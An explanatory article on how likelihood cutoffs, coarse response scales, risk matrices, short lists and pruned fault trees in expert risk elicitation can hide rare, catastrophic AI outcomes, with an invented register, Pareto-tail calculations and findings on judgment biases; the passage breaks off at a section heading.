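# How probability floors and tail truncation in risk elicitation hide catastrophic AI outcomes

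## What is risk elicitation, and where can a rare catastrophe drop out of it?

Risk elicitation is a structured exercise in which people name harmful outcomes and judge how likely and how bad each one would be. Governments use it to plan for emergencies, companies use it to decide which dangers of a product need controls, and AI researchers use it to quantify harms that nobody has yet seen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study that took 272 experts through three rounds of questions about 24 AI risks in late 2025. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was 10% or more, assuming that nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards. "Catastrophe" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

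So elicitation can reveal catastrophes, but it has difficulty with those that experts consider much rarer or much larger than these. Before the results are published, the organisers make many choices about what to ask experts and which answers to keep. Several common choices remove rare outcomes without anyone having decided that those outcomes don't matter.

### Why judgement stands in for records

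Insurers can price car crashes by counting past ones, but no AI disaster has killed a million people, so there are none to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that many databases of smaller AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. These databases therefore collect the events that drew public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe. There is no relevant history for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

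Other hazardous industries have ways of estimating the probability of disasters they have rarely or never seen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures of parts and people, gave each a probability, and calculated the chance of the accident from how those failures combine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that this method works where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, and that general-purpose AI in open-ended settings doesn't meet that condition. Part of the reason, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that an optimisation procedure rather than a human designer produces a model's inner workings, so developers have no complete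 blueprint to search for weak points.

The experimental literature doesn't fill the gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews that literature and finds that most studies of the relevant capabilities give no probabilities. Its summary goes no further than "weakly plausible", because nobody has a validated model for combining the separate pieces of evidence.

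Anyone who wants a likelihood for the worst AI outcomes therefore has to ask people for one. Whether their answer counts as a probability is an old question, and risk analysts still rely on the reply Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They used "frequency" for what one measures in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To put degrees of belief on a common scale, they imagined a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you are exactly as confident that a horse will win as you are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, your probability for the horse is 0.632. On this view, a lack of data is a reason to use probability. But the basket gets harder to use as events get rarer. A belief of 1 in 100,000 needs 100,000 coupons, and it is doubtful that many people can feel the difference between one coupon in that basket and ten.

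### A list that nobody can finish

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario $s_i$ comes with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

To see the shape of a risk, sort the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage $x$, add up the probabilities of every scenario at least that bad:

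$$P(x) = \sum_{x_i \ge x} p_i$$

Plotting this against damage gives a curve that falls from left to right. The rare, extreme outcomes are at the far right, in the tail. Tail truncation means removing the tail, on purpose or as a side effect.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common saying that risk is probability times consequence. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the expected harm, which is useful but doesn't show how likely each level of harm is. For example, a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths both have an expected harm of ten deaths, but hardly anyone would plan for them in the same way. The EU AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "combination"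 leaves room for quite different results.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had already found a weakness in this definition. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analyst's list is finite, so people should worry about the scenarios the analyst failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that any list would be incomplete, and added a row for scenario $N+1$, labelled "other", with its own probability. They thought analysts could estimate that probability from evidence as they would any other, and that they would always have at least the evidence that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet. TU Delft's university textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method. A more descriptive name for the added row is a residual line, since it holds the combined probability of everything not listed separately.

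Years of operation without a surprise are some evidence that unlisted failures are rare in a fleet of similar reactors. Such evidence is weaker for AI, where the record is short and the systems keep changing. But if a table of risks has no residual line for unlisted outcomes and readers treat it as complete, they are in effect giving every such outcome a probability of zero.

### From scope to register

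Ziosi and colleagues follow the international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An elicitation covers the first four, and then someone writes up the results. Organisers can mostly choose their own methods throughout. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and AI companies' Seoul summit commitments all recommend risk assessments of this sort but leave the methods largely undefined.

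In planning, the organisers settle the subject, the time horizon and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. AI companies set those criteria in their frontier safety frameworks (their published policies on severe risks), mostly by what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues looked five years ahead. The British government also looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for deliberate attacks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A short horizon misses any catastrophe that is very unlikely soon but much more likely later. A risk can also fall outside an assessment's scope and be covered in another document. The British guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, alongside climate change, and officials assess chronic risks by a separate method.

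The next step is to list the risks. Experts may brainstorm, sometimes with prompt words such as "more" or "less" that make them imagine a process departing from its design, or the organisers may start from a catalogue. Saeri and colleagues used an earlier synthesis of 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which fit into 24 categories. A top-N list, which has a fixed or small number of places, omits any risk that ranks too low. Broad categories cause a milder form of this problem, because an extreme scenario can fall within one without anyone picturing it. The British assessment goes further by cutting off the tail of each risk before anyone scores it. It specifies a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which the guide describes as the worst plausible version once officials have excluded "highly unlikely extremes".

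The experts then answer, in many exercises by the Delphi method, which originated at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Each expert gives ratings and reasons anonymously, sees what the others wrote, and may revise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert gives a best guess and an interval around it. A rare outcome can drop out at this step if the answer scale is too coarse to include a probability that small. A scale can also be too coarse at the severe end. The top level in the study by Saeri and colleagues began at a million deaths, so human extinction was grouped with disasters thousands of times smaller. They acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent, since "authoritarian lock-in" was listed with a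 million deaths when it might belong closer to 100 million.

The analysts must then combine the answers into one estimate. Saeri and colleagues used means, and noted that these summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. A median, the other common choice, can hide a catastrophe that only a minority takes seriously, because it stays the same however high the minority's estimates are.

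In the evaluation stage that follows, assessors score and rank the risks, usually on a grid of likelihood against impact. The ISO 31000 standard advises prioritizing risks by impact weighted by likelihood. A likelihood cutoff at this stage removes every risk below a set probability, however severe.

The remaining risks go into a risk register, a table of an organisation's identified risks with the likelihood, severity, owner and response for each. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should document its scope, assumptions and methods, which a reader would need to work out what is missing. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is a public example with 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. It is the external version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, in which a department or other government body owns each risk and must assess it,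 according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Even if experts named and scored a rare outcome, it can be lost at this last step through a materiality cutoff, a rule that only risks important enough to a stated audience or purpose need appear.

### Two kinds of probability floor

A probability floor is any lower limit on the likelihoods that an exercise records. It can be a rule about which risks to keep or a limit on which answers to allow, and the two produce different errors.

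A likelihood cutoff can remove a rare catastrophe from an assessment by excluding risks below a minimum probability. Under a Cabinet Office methodology released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 (0.001%) chance of happening in the next year to enter the National Security Risk Assessment. Attacks could also qualify through credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry them out and that the country was vulnerable. Officials placed risks that fell short "under review" and left them out of the assessment. A cutoff can only lower the recorded total, and the amount of expected harm it removes depends on how bad the excluded outcomes would have been.

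A response floor is the smallest nonzero answer a scale allows. Suppose a form accepts only whole percentages and an expert believes the chance of some catastrophe is 0.1%. The expert can write 0, which records the catastrophe as impossible, or 1, which overstates the expert's belief tenfold. If 100 people with that same belief fill in the form, their mean answer could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone rounds down, to 1%, if everyone rounds up. The mean matches their belief only if exactly ten of them round up, and nothing in the exercise encourages that split.

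Wide bands also hide differences between risks. The lowest likelihood band on the British register is "<0.2%", so a 1-in-600 risk and a 1-in-60,000 risk occupy the same row. The hundredfold difference between them is lost even if everyone reports their beliefs accurately.

Both floors can affect the same exercise. If the form accepts only whole percentages and the cutoff is 0.5%, the 0.1% catastrophe stays in when the experts round up to 1% and drops out when they round down to 0%. Their actual estimate is below the cutoff either way, so the rounding determines whether the catastrophe is included. A reader who sees the cutoff in the methodology will probably assume that the cutoff determined this.

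### Why organisers put up with this

There are sensible reasons for these practices, and the most obvious is limited attention. The Cabinet Office methodology calls the national assessment "pragmatically selective", and the US standards agency NIST, in guidance that Saeri and colleagues cite, says organisations must triage because their resources are finite and risks differ in severity. Nobody can plan separately for 1,725 risks, and a register with a separate plan for each would make the urgent ones hard to find.

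The UK Government also defends its standard scales because they let businesses and emergency planners compare different threats, such as a flood and a cyber attack, and set priorities. But on a five-point scale, all disasters above a certain size get the same top score. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, observed that the highest impact score then began at 1,000 deaths. If the scale had continued in the same steps, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8.

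People also distrust tiny probabilities, with some good reason. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. American aviation uses a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, but aircraft have well-characterised parts and known operating conditions. An AI panel that gave any outcome a probability of one in a billion would lack that support.

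Hilton uses this distrust to argue against the cutoff. A rule that excludes everything below 1 in 100,000 works only if someone can estimate the likelihood reasonably well. Where nobody can, assessors exclude risks based on the same speculative figures that made people wary. A panel that can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million can't tell which side of the cutoff a catastrophe falls on. The Cabinet Office methodology also listed a lack of evidence as a separate reason for excluding a risk, and much of what people fear from advanced AI would meet that criterion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* instead treats thin evidence as a reason to collect more through incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

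## How much expected harm can a cutoff remove?

Hilton objected that nobody can estimate small probabilities well enough to apply a likelihood cutoff. Even with perfect estimates, a cutoff can remove nearly all the expected harm from an assessment. The invented risk register below lists five outcomes that AI systems might cause over the next five years.

| Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths | Passes a 1% cutoff? |
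|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| 3% | 10,000 | 300 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 5,000 | No |
| 0.05% | 1 billion | 500,000 | No |

The five rows add up to 505,450 expected deaths. A 1% cutoff keeps only the first three, which account for 450 of those deaths, or less than 0.1% of the total. The shortened register still looks like most of the original because it keeps most of the rows.

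An organisation that audited its own cutoff could easily underestimate how much expected harm the cutoff removes. If nobody had thought of the billion-death outcome, the total would be only 5,450, and the 450 left after the cutoff would be about 8% of it.

The result hardly depends on the 0.05% being right. If the panel had overstated that probability a thousandfold, the last row would still contribute 500 expected deaths, more than the three remaining rows combined. This doesn't settle whether so small a chance deserves its full weight in a decision, but someone who reads only the shortened register has no reason to consider the question.

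Experience is unlikely to expose the problem either. The chance that any of the removed outcomes happens within five years is about 0.55%, so the cutoff would look harmless in more than 99 of every 100 such periods. It may also feel harmless because people can treat small probabilities as zero. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reports research in which people did this for probabilities up to about 5%, a range that covers the bottom three rows.

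### Harm on a curve

Five hand-picked rows show only that the loss can be enormous. For a more general answer, suppose that some harmful event has happened and the only question is how bad it will be. Let $P(x)$ be the chance that the damage is at least $x$, as on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. A tail is "heavy" if this chance falls slowly as the damage grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law:

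$$P(x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{a}, \quad x \ge x_{\min}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the smallest damage the formula covers, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Each doubling of the damage halves the probability if $a$ is 1 and quarters it if $a$ is 2.

Now remove the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes, for instance the worst 1%. To find how much expected harm goes with them, line up all the outcomes from worst to mildest and let $u$ be a position in the line, from 0 at the worst end to 1 at the mildest. An outcome's position is also the chance of damage at least that bad, so $P(x) = u$. Solving for $x$ gives the damage at each position:

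$$x(u) = x_{\min}\, u^{-1/a}$$

The average damage is the area under this function from 0 to 1. The worst fraction $q$ contributes the area from 0 to $q$, which for $a$ above 1 is

$$\int_0^q x_{\min}\, u^{-1/a}\, du = x_{\min}\, \frac{q^{\,1-1/a}}{1-1/a}$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the whole area, $x_{\min}/(1-1/a)$. Dividing the part by the whole cancels everything except the power of $q$:

$$\text{share of expected harm removed} = q^{(a-1)/a}$$

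With $a = 1.2$ the power is 1/6, so dropping the worst 1% of outcomes removes 46% of the expected harm. With $a = 2$ it removes 10%. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* applies the same mathematics to American fortunes, whose exponent is about 1.1 in the notation used here, and finds that the richer half of the population holds about 94% of the money.

An exponential tail is much thinner, because each extra unit of damage cuts the probability by the same proportion. The damage at position $u$ is then $m \ln(1/u)$, where $m$ is the average damage, and the same steps give a removed share of $q(1 + \ln(1/q))$. Cutting off the worst 1% of outcomes therefore removes 5.6% of the expected harm.

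| Tail | Expected harm lost with the worst 1% | With the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Pareto, $a = 2$ | 10% | 3.2% |
| Pareto, $a = 1.5$ | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, $a = 1.2$ | 46% | 32% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a cutoff ten times lower. With an exponential tail, the lower cutoff removes almost none of the expected harm, but with a Pareto tail with $a = 1.2$, it still removes about a third.

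These figures also assume that the event has already happened. If the event has only a 10% chance of happening, then a cutoff at an overall probability of 1% removes the worst tenth of its outcomes. With $a = 1.2$, those outcomes account for 68% of the expected harm.

As $a$ falls towards 1, the removed share rises towards 100%. At 1 or below, the formula no longer applies because the area under the curve, and therefore the average damage, is infinite, and the part of it above any finite cutoff is infinite too. A real record always has a finite average because it contains finitely many events. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average is a poor guide to the next record, because one huge event can change it greatly. The paper's estimates of $a$ are about 0.8 for both solar flares and the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 (battle deaths relative to population).

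Deaths can't be infinite, so a realistic curve must have an upper limit. With $a = 1$, a smallest event of 100 deaths and a ceiling of 8 billion, the average is finite again, but the worst 1% of outcomes still account for about 76% of it. The invented register is more extreme. Between its last two rows, the damage rises a thousandfold while the chance of at least that much damage falls only elevenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35.

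### Nobody has measured the tail for AI

Nobody knows the shape of the tail for AI harm, so nobody can say which line of that table applies, if any does. The exponential is popular mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss drawn from some distribution, with the exponential as one of the simplest options. They point out that even this model needs someone to specify the distribution of losses, which nobody can do without some idea of what could go wrong.

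Past incidents are especially misleading if the tail is heavy, because the worst harm on record tends to keep increasing as the record gets longer. With $a = 1.2$, a record with ten times as many events will typically have a worst case about seven times as bad. The worst AI incident so far is therefore a poor guide to how bad a later one could be.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. In this toy model, some property of an AI system, such as the computing resources behind it, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while that property is below a critical value, but jumps to a different state above it. Under certain assumptions, the resulting losses follow a Pareto-like tail. In the paper's worked example, this happens only if the property itself has a heavy tail, and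 Perrier allows that its tail might thin out exponentially instead. The model describes one way a heavy tail could arise, but Perrier acknowledges that there is little data to show whether it has.

There is a little evidence from actual losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the tail is thickening. The incidents they cite progress from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. They also note that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause many losses at once. This suggests that the worst incidents are getting worse, but it is not nearly enough to estimate $a$. Even with far more data, several curves might fit. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes skewed quantities that look like power laws but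 may not be. Forest fires, for example, might follow a power law only up to a certain size, above which their frequency falls off faster.

The estimated size of an outcome also depends on which losses the assessor counts. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. A register that counted only direct damage would include a small fraction of that loss, even before anyone applied a cutoff.

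### Splitting a risk, or changing the period

Unlike a smooth curve, a risk register is divided into rows. Somebody decided where one risk ends and another begins, and a likelihood cutoff applies to the risks as they divided them.

Suppose experts agree on a 2% chance over five years that someone uses AI to cause a pandemic. This risk passes a 1% cutoff. An analyst who wants more detail then divides it into four routes, perhaps by type of attacker, with a 0.5% chance each. All four fall below the cutoff, so the pandemic disappears from the register even though no expert has changed their estimate. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the register now omits 200,000 expected deaths. Grouping risks has the opposite effect. Twenty unrelated risks of 0.1% each would pass the same cutoff if someone put them under one heading.

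The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defence projects, names "accident splitting" as a way to change the apparent results. It also says that no single level is correct for defining a safety issue. The ministry warns that experts who know the scoring framework may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. A team that wanted a risk to fall below a cutoff could split it into smaller risks without altering any estimate.

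Analysts can split risks in good faith, and careful ones may do it more than careless ones. Talbot (2017), *What's right with risk matrices?*, recommends that every entry specify a consequence, an asset, a source and an event. Under that advice, "compromise of sensitive information" becomes several narrower risks, including a mistaken upload by untrained staff and espionage by a competitor. This helps in choosing controls, since these two risks call for different ones, but each narrower risk is less likely than the broad one. In general, if an analyst divides a risk of total probability $p$ into more than $p/c$ equally likely parts, every part falls below a cutoff $c$ and the whole risk disappears from the assessment.

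One partial remedy is to test the combined probability of everything the cutoff would remove. This wouldn't help with the invented register, where the two removed rows have a combined probability of only 0.55%. Nuclear regulators have their own rules on omitted scenarios.

The assessment period matters as much as the division into rows. If a catastrophe has a constant 0.5% chance each year, the chance of avoiding it for $n$ years is $0.995^n$, so the chance that it happens is

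$$1 - 0.995^n$$

If the probability of a catastrophe is a constant 0.5% per year, it accumulates to 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. A 1% cutoff would drop the catastrophe from a one-year assessment but keep it in a five-year one.

The British government creates a similar problem by assessing accidents over five years and deliberate attacks over two. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists the National Risk Register's likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. An accident with a 0.5% yearly chance has about a 2.5% chance of happening over five years, which puts it in the middle band. A deliberate attack with the same yearly chance has just under a 1% chance over two years, so it falls one band lower.

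A constant yearly chance may be too simple for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months. Nobody knows how that translates into danger, but if a 0.5% yearly chance doubled only once a year, the five-year total would be almost 15%, rather than the 2.5% an assessor would get by multiplying the first year's figure by five.

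### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of an explicit cutoff. The matrix is a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, and the colour or score in each cell sets a risk's priority. If the organisation does nothing about risks in green cells, the colours work as a cutoff.

A matrix can rank the four largest outcomes in the invented register in exactly the reverse order of their expected harm. This happens with the British likelihood bands, numbered 1 to 5, and a severity scale whose top score begins at 1,000 deaths, as the British one did when Hilton wrote. All four outcomes score 5 for severity, but their likelihood scores fall from 4 for the thousand-death outcome to 1 for the billion-death outcome. The thousand-death outcome therefore ranks as the most urgent of the four and the billion-death outcome as the least.

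*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) mathematically analyses such failures, including "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. The Ministry of Defence guidance explains why. If each band covers a tenfold range, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. An open-ended top band can hide even larger differences. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil industry, describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss therefore falls in the same band as a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

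Cox also showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. A machine that spills ten pounds of fuel once a week rates as "high", while one that spills an ounce five times an hour rates as "medium", even though it loses 52.5 pounds a week.

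In that example the matrix exaggerates the rarer, larger event. Cox found that this can happen systematically when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, illustrate this with a two-by-two grid. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, both scales are split at one half, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.035, and the grid rates it "medium" because its severity is in the upper half. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales has about four times the expected harm but is rated "low". Cox concluded that for hazards like these, the matrix can be worse than picking at random.

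A matrix can overrate or underrate a rare catastrophe, depending on how fast severity rises as likelihood falls. In the two-by-two example, severity is capped at 1 and can't offset the falling frequency, so the matrix overrates the rare event. In the invented register, severity rises much faster than likelihood falls, so the matrix underrates the rare event. When the tail is heavy, we should expect the matrix to underrate rare events.

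Making a matrix more logical can make this worse. Cox asked what colouring would satisfy three modest conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out with sketches of the proofs:

- Any risk in a red cell must be greater than any risk in a green one.
- A small rise in likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red.
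- Equal risks should get the same colour, at least in the red and green cells.

Together these conditions require every cell in the lowest-likelihood row to be green, however severe the outcome. The lowest band starts at zero, so even its most severe cell includes outcomes so improbable that their expected harm is negligible. Because each cell has only one colour, the rare catastrophes in it that carry substantial expected harm are coloured green too. The military standard breaks Cox's conditions by rating an "improbable" catastrophe as "medium", which keeps such outcomes out of the lowest category.

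Scoring the cells creates further problems, because the numbers on the two scales are usually only ranks. Wolters Kluwer criticises UK aviation guidance that appears to multiply such ranks, which implies without justification that one cell is "twice as risky" as another. In a US Army matrix that Wall examines, the scores match a weighted sum of 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the severity rank. A catastrophe that will "almost never" happen gets 2.8, while an "almost certain" event with marginal consequences gets 3.2. Whether that order is right depends on how bad the catastrophe is, which the word "catastrophic" doesn't specify.

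Adding ranks can work if every step on both scales multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The summed score then stands for the logarithm of the risk, as in the shipping matrix on the Ministry of Defence page. The method fails for outcomes beyond the top step. Readers can also misunderstand such scales. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, Sutherland and colleagues found that participants understood a matrix better when its labels grew in proportion to the underlying values (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5.

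It is less clear how much these faults matter in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on infections from blood transfusions in Canada, where the more severe infections were indeed rarer. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the reversal Cox had predicted appeared only when the researchers added data points generated from a fitted curve. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, however, found no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, and found that small changes in the category boundaries could reorder the priorities.

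Talbot accepts all of Cox's limitations but defends matrices, arguing that critics have mistaken their purpose, which is triage. If a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Talbot thinks most of the flaws appear only when someone uses the matrix on its own. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends the matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, and says it should not be the only technique for examining complex or high-consequence issues.

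This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about poor resolution. It is less convincing about risks that drop off the list, because triage is safe only if someone looks again at the risks that were set aside. An organisation could do this by sending every outcome in the top severity band to closer analysis, however unlikely it seemed. This rule would keep both bottom rows in the invented register, but it would take more work.

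Talbot advises assessors to rate "the worst credible scenario" rather than the worst case. For example, a slip in a kitchen can kill, but bruises are a more credible result. Talbot suggests that an organisation that also cares about deaths from kitchen falls can list them separately. Leaving them out probably omits little of the expected harm. But if an assessor of AI risks records only the worst credible scenario for a heavy-tailed outcome, the register may omit most of the expected harm, and sorting it later can't recover scenarios that nobody wrote down.

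## What happens to risks that are left off a short list?

A top-N list removes risks by rank, whatever their probability. A risk that experts put at 5% will always pass a 1% likelihood cutoff, but it stays on a top-ten list only while fewer than ten other risks rank above it. Adding a new risk to the ranking can therefore push it off the list, even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

A risk left off a short list can still be quite likely. If ten risks each have a 60% chance of happening, a list of the top ten would omit a risk with a 50% chance. An omitted risk can't be as likely when the entries are mutually exclusive answers to one question, such as what will cause human extinction, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. But the fourth most likely cause could still have a probability of almost 25%, and a list of three would omit it.

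What a short list leaves out also depends on how the organisers rank outcomes. In the invented register above, the three most likely outcomes are the same three that pass the 1% cutoff, and they account for less than 0.1% of expected deaths. The top three by expected deaths would account for more than 99.9%. A short list ranked by expected deaths can therefore keep the worst outcomes, but only if someone thought of them and judged them sensibly before the ranking, which people do badly when they start from an incomplete list.

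### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of things that could go wrong. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. In this study, the failure was a car that wouldn't start, delaying the driver's trip by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 such delays each branch caused.

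*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 college students saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned all of them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who remembered the missing causes should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems". On the first pruned tree, that would have raised that category's share from 7.8% to 46.8%, but the students gave it only 14%.

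| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on full tree | "Other" on pruned tree | If they forgot the missing branches | If they remembered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

The "forgot" column shows the answers expected if students forgot the missing branches entirely, calculated by deleting those branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100%. The students who saw the first pruned tree, which left out the starting and ignition systems, gave answers very close to these. They attributed 43.2% of the failures to the battery, up from 26.4% on the full tree and exactly the figure in the "forgot" column.

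The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject showed less of this "pruning bias" but still didn't fully correct for it.

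Slovic and colleagues report that in a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. This may be the more serious effect for risk assessment, because a panel that forgets the unlisted risks may underestimate the total risk, while one that only gives the listed risks too much weight could still get the total about right.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this effect. One was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another was ambiguity about which causes belong under which branch. The third was credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. They found that availability was the main cause and that ambiguity also contributed.

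Readers of a short list of AI threat models, such as the one in Anthropic's safety framework, are in much the same position as the people shown the pruned tree. These readers may be worse off than the mechanics, who could presumably remember many cars with faulty ignitions, because nobody has comparable memories of AI catastrophes.

### Probabilities of descriptions

The main theory of such effects is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory*. In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however you describe it. In support theory, people judge descriptions, which the theory calls hypotheses, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each hypothesis has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that the person can bring to mind. The judged probability that hypothesis $H$ is true rather than its alternative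 $A$ is $H$'s share of the total support:

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

The key assumption is that "unpacking" a hypothesis by naming some of the cases it covers generally increases its support. People tend to judge "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more probable than "death due to an accident", even though both cover the same deaths.

Suppose a panel's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 1 and its support for "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" is 9. The panel's judged probability of a catastrophe is then 10%. Rewording either hypothesis can change that probability, even if the panel learns nothing new about AI. Suppose the organisers reword the first as "AI causes a catastrophe through an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids, loss of control or some other route", and its support doubles to 2. The probability rises to 2/11,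 or about 18%. If they instead list the ways in which things might go well, and support for the alternative doubles to 18, the probability falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

The fault-tree results fit this account. Deleting the ignition branch moves ignition failures into "all other problems", where few people think of them, so they contribute little support. A residual line has the same weakness if experts fill it in from memory, because "other" is too vague to remind them of specific risks.

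The earlier example, which split a 2% pandemic risk into four routes, assumed that the experts' total wouldn't change. Support theory predicts that if they judged each route separately, their answers would add up to more than 2%. Suppose they gave each route 0.8%, for a total of 3.2%. All four would still fall below a 1% cutoff, so the register would omit the pandemic even though the experts' answers implied a higher risk than before.

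Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked about frequencies ("for every 100 times"), so wording might affect answers more in an AI survey that asks for the probability of a single event.

In the theory's original form, the judged probabilities of two hypotheses must add up to 100% if exactly one of them is true. Idson, Krantz and colleagues note in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that earlier experiments had found pairs that added up to less. They found totals above and below 100% in their own experiments and extended the theory to allow for both. So an analyst has no fixed factor for correcting a survey that grouped risks together.

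### When a list makes a risk look too likely

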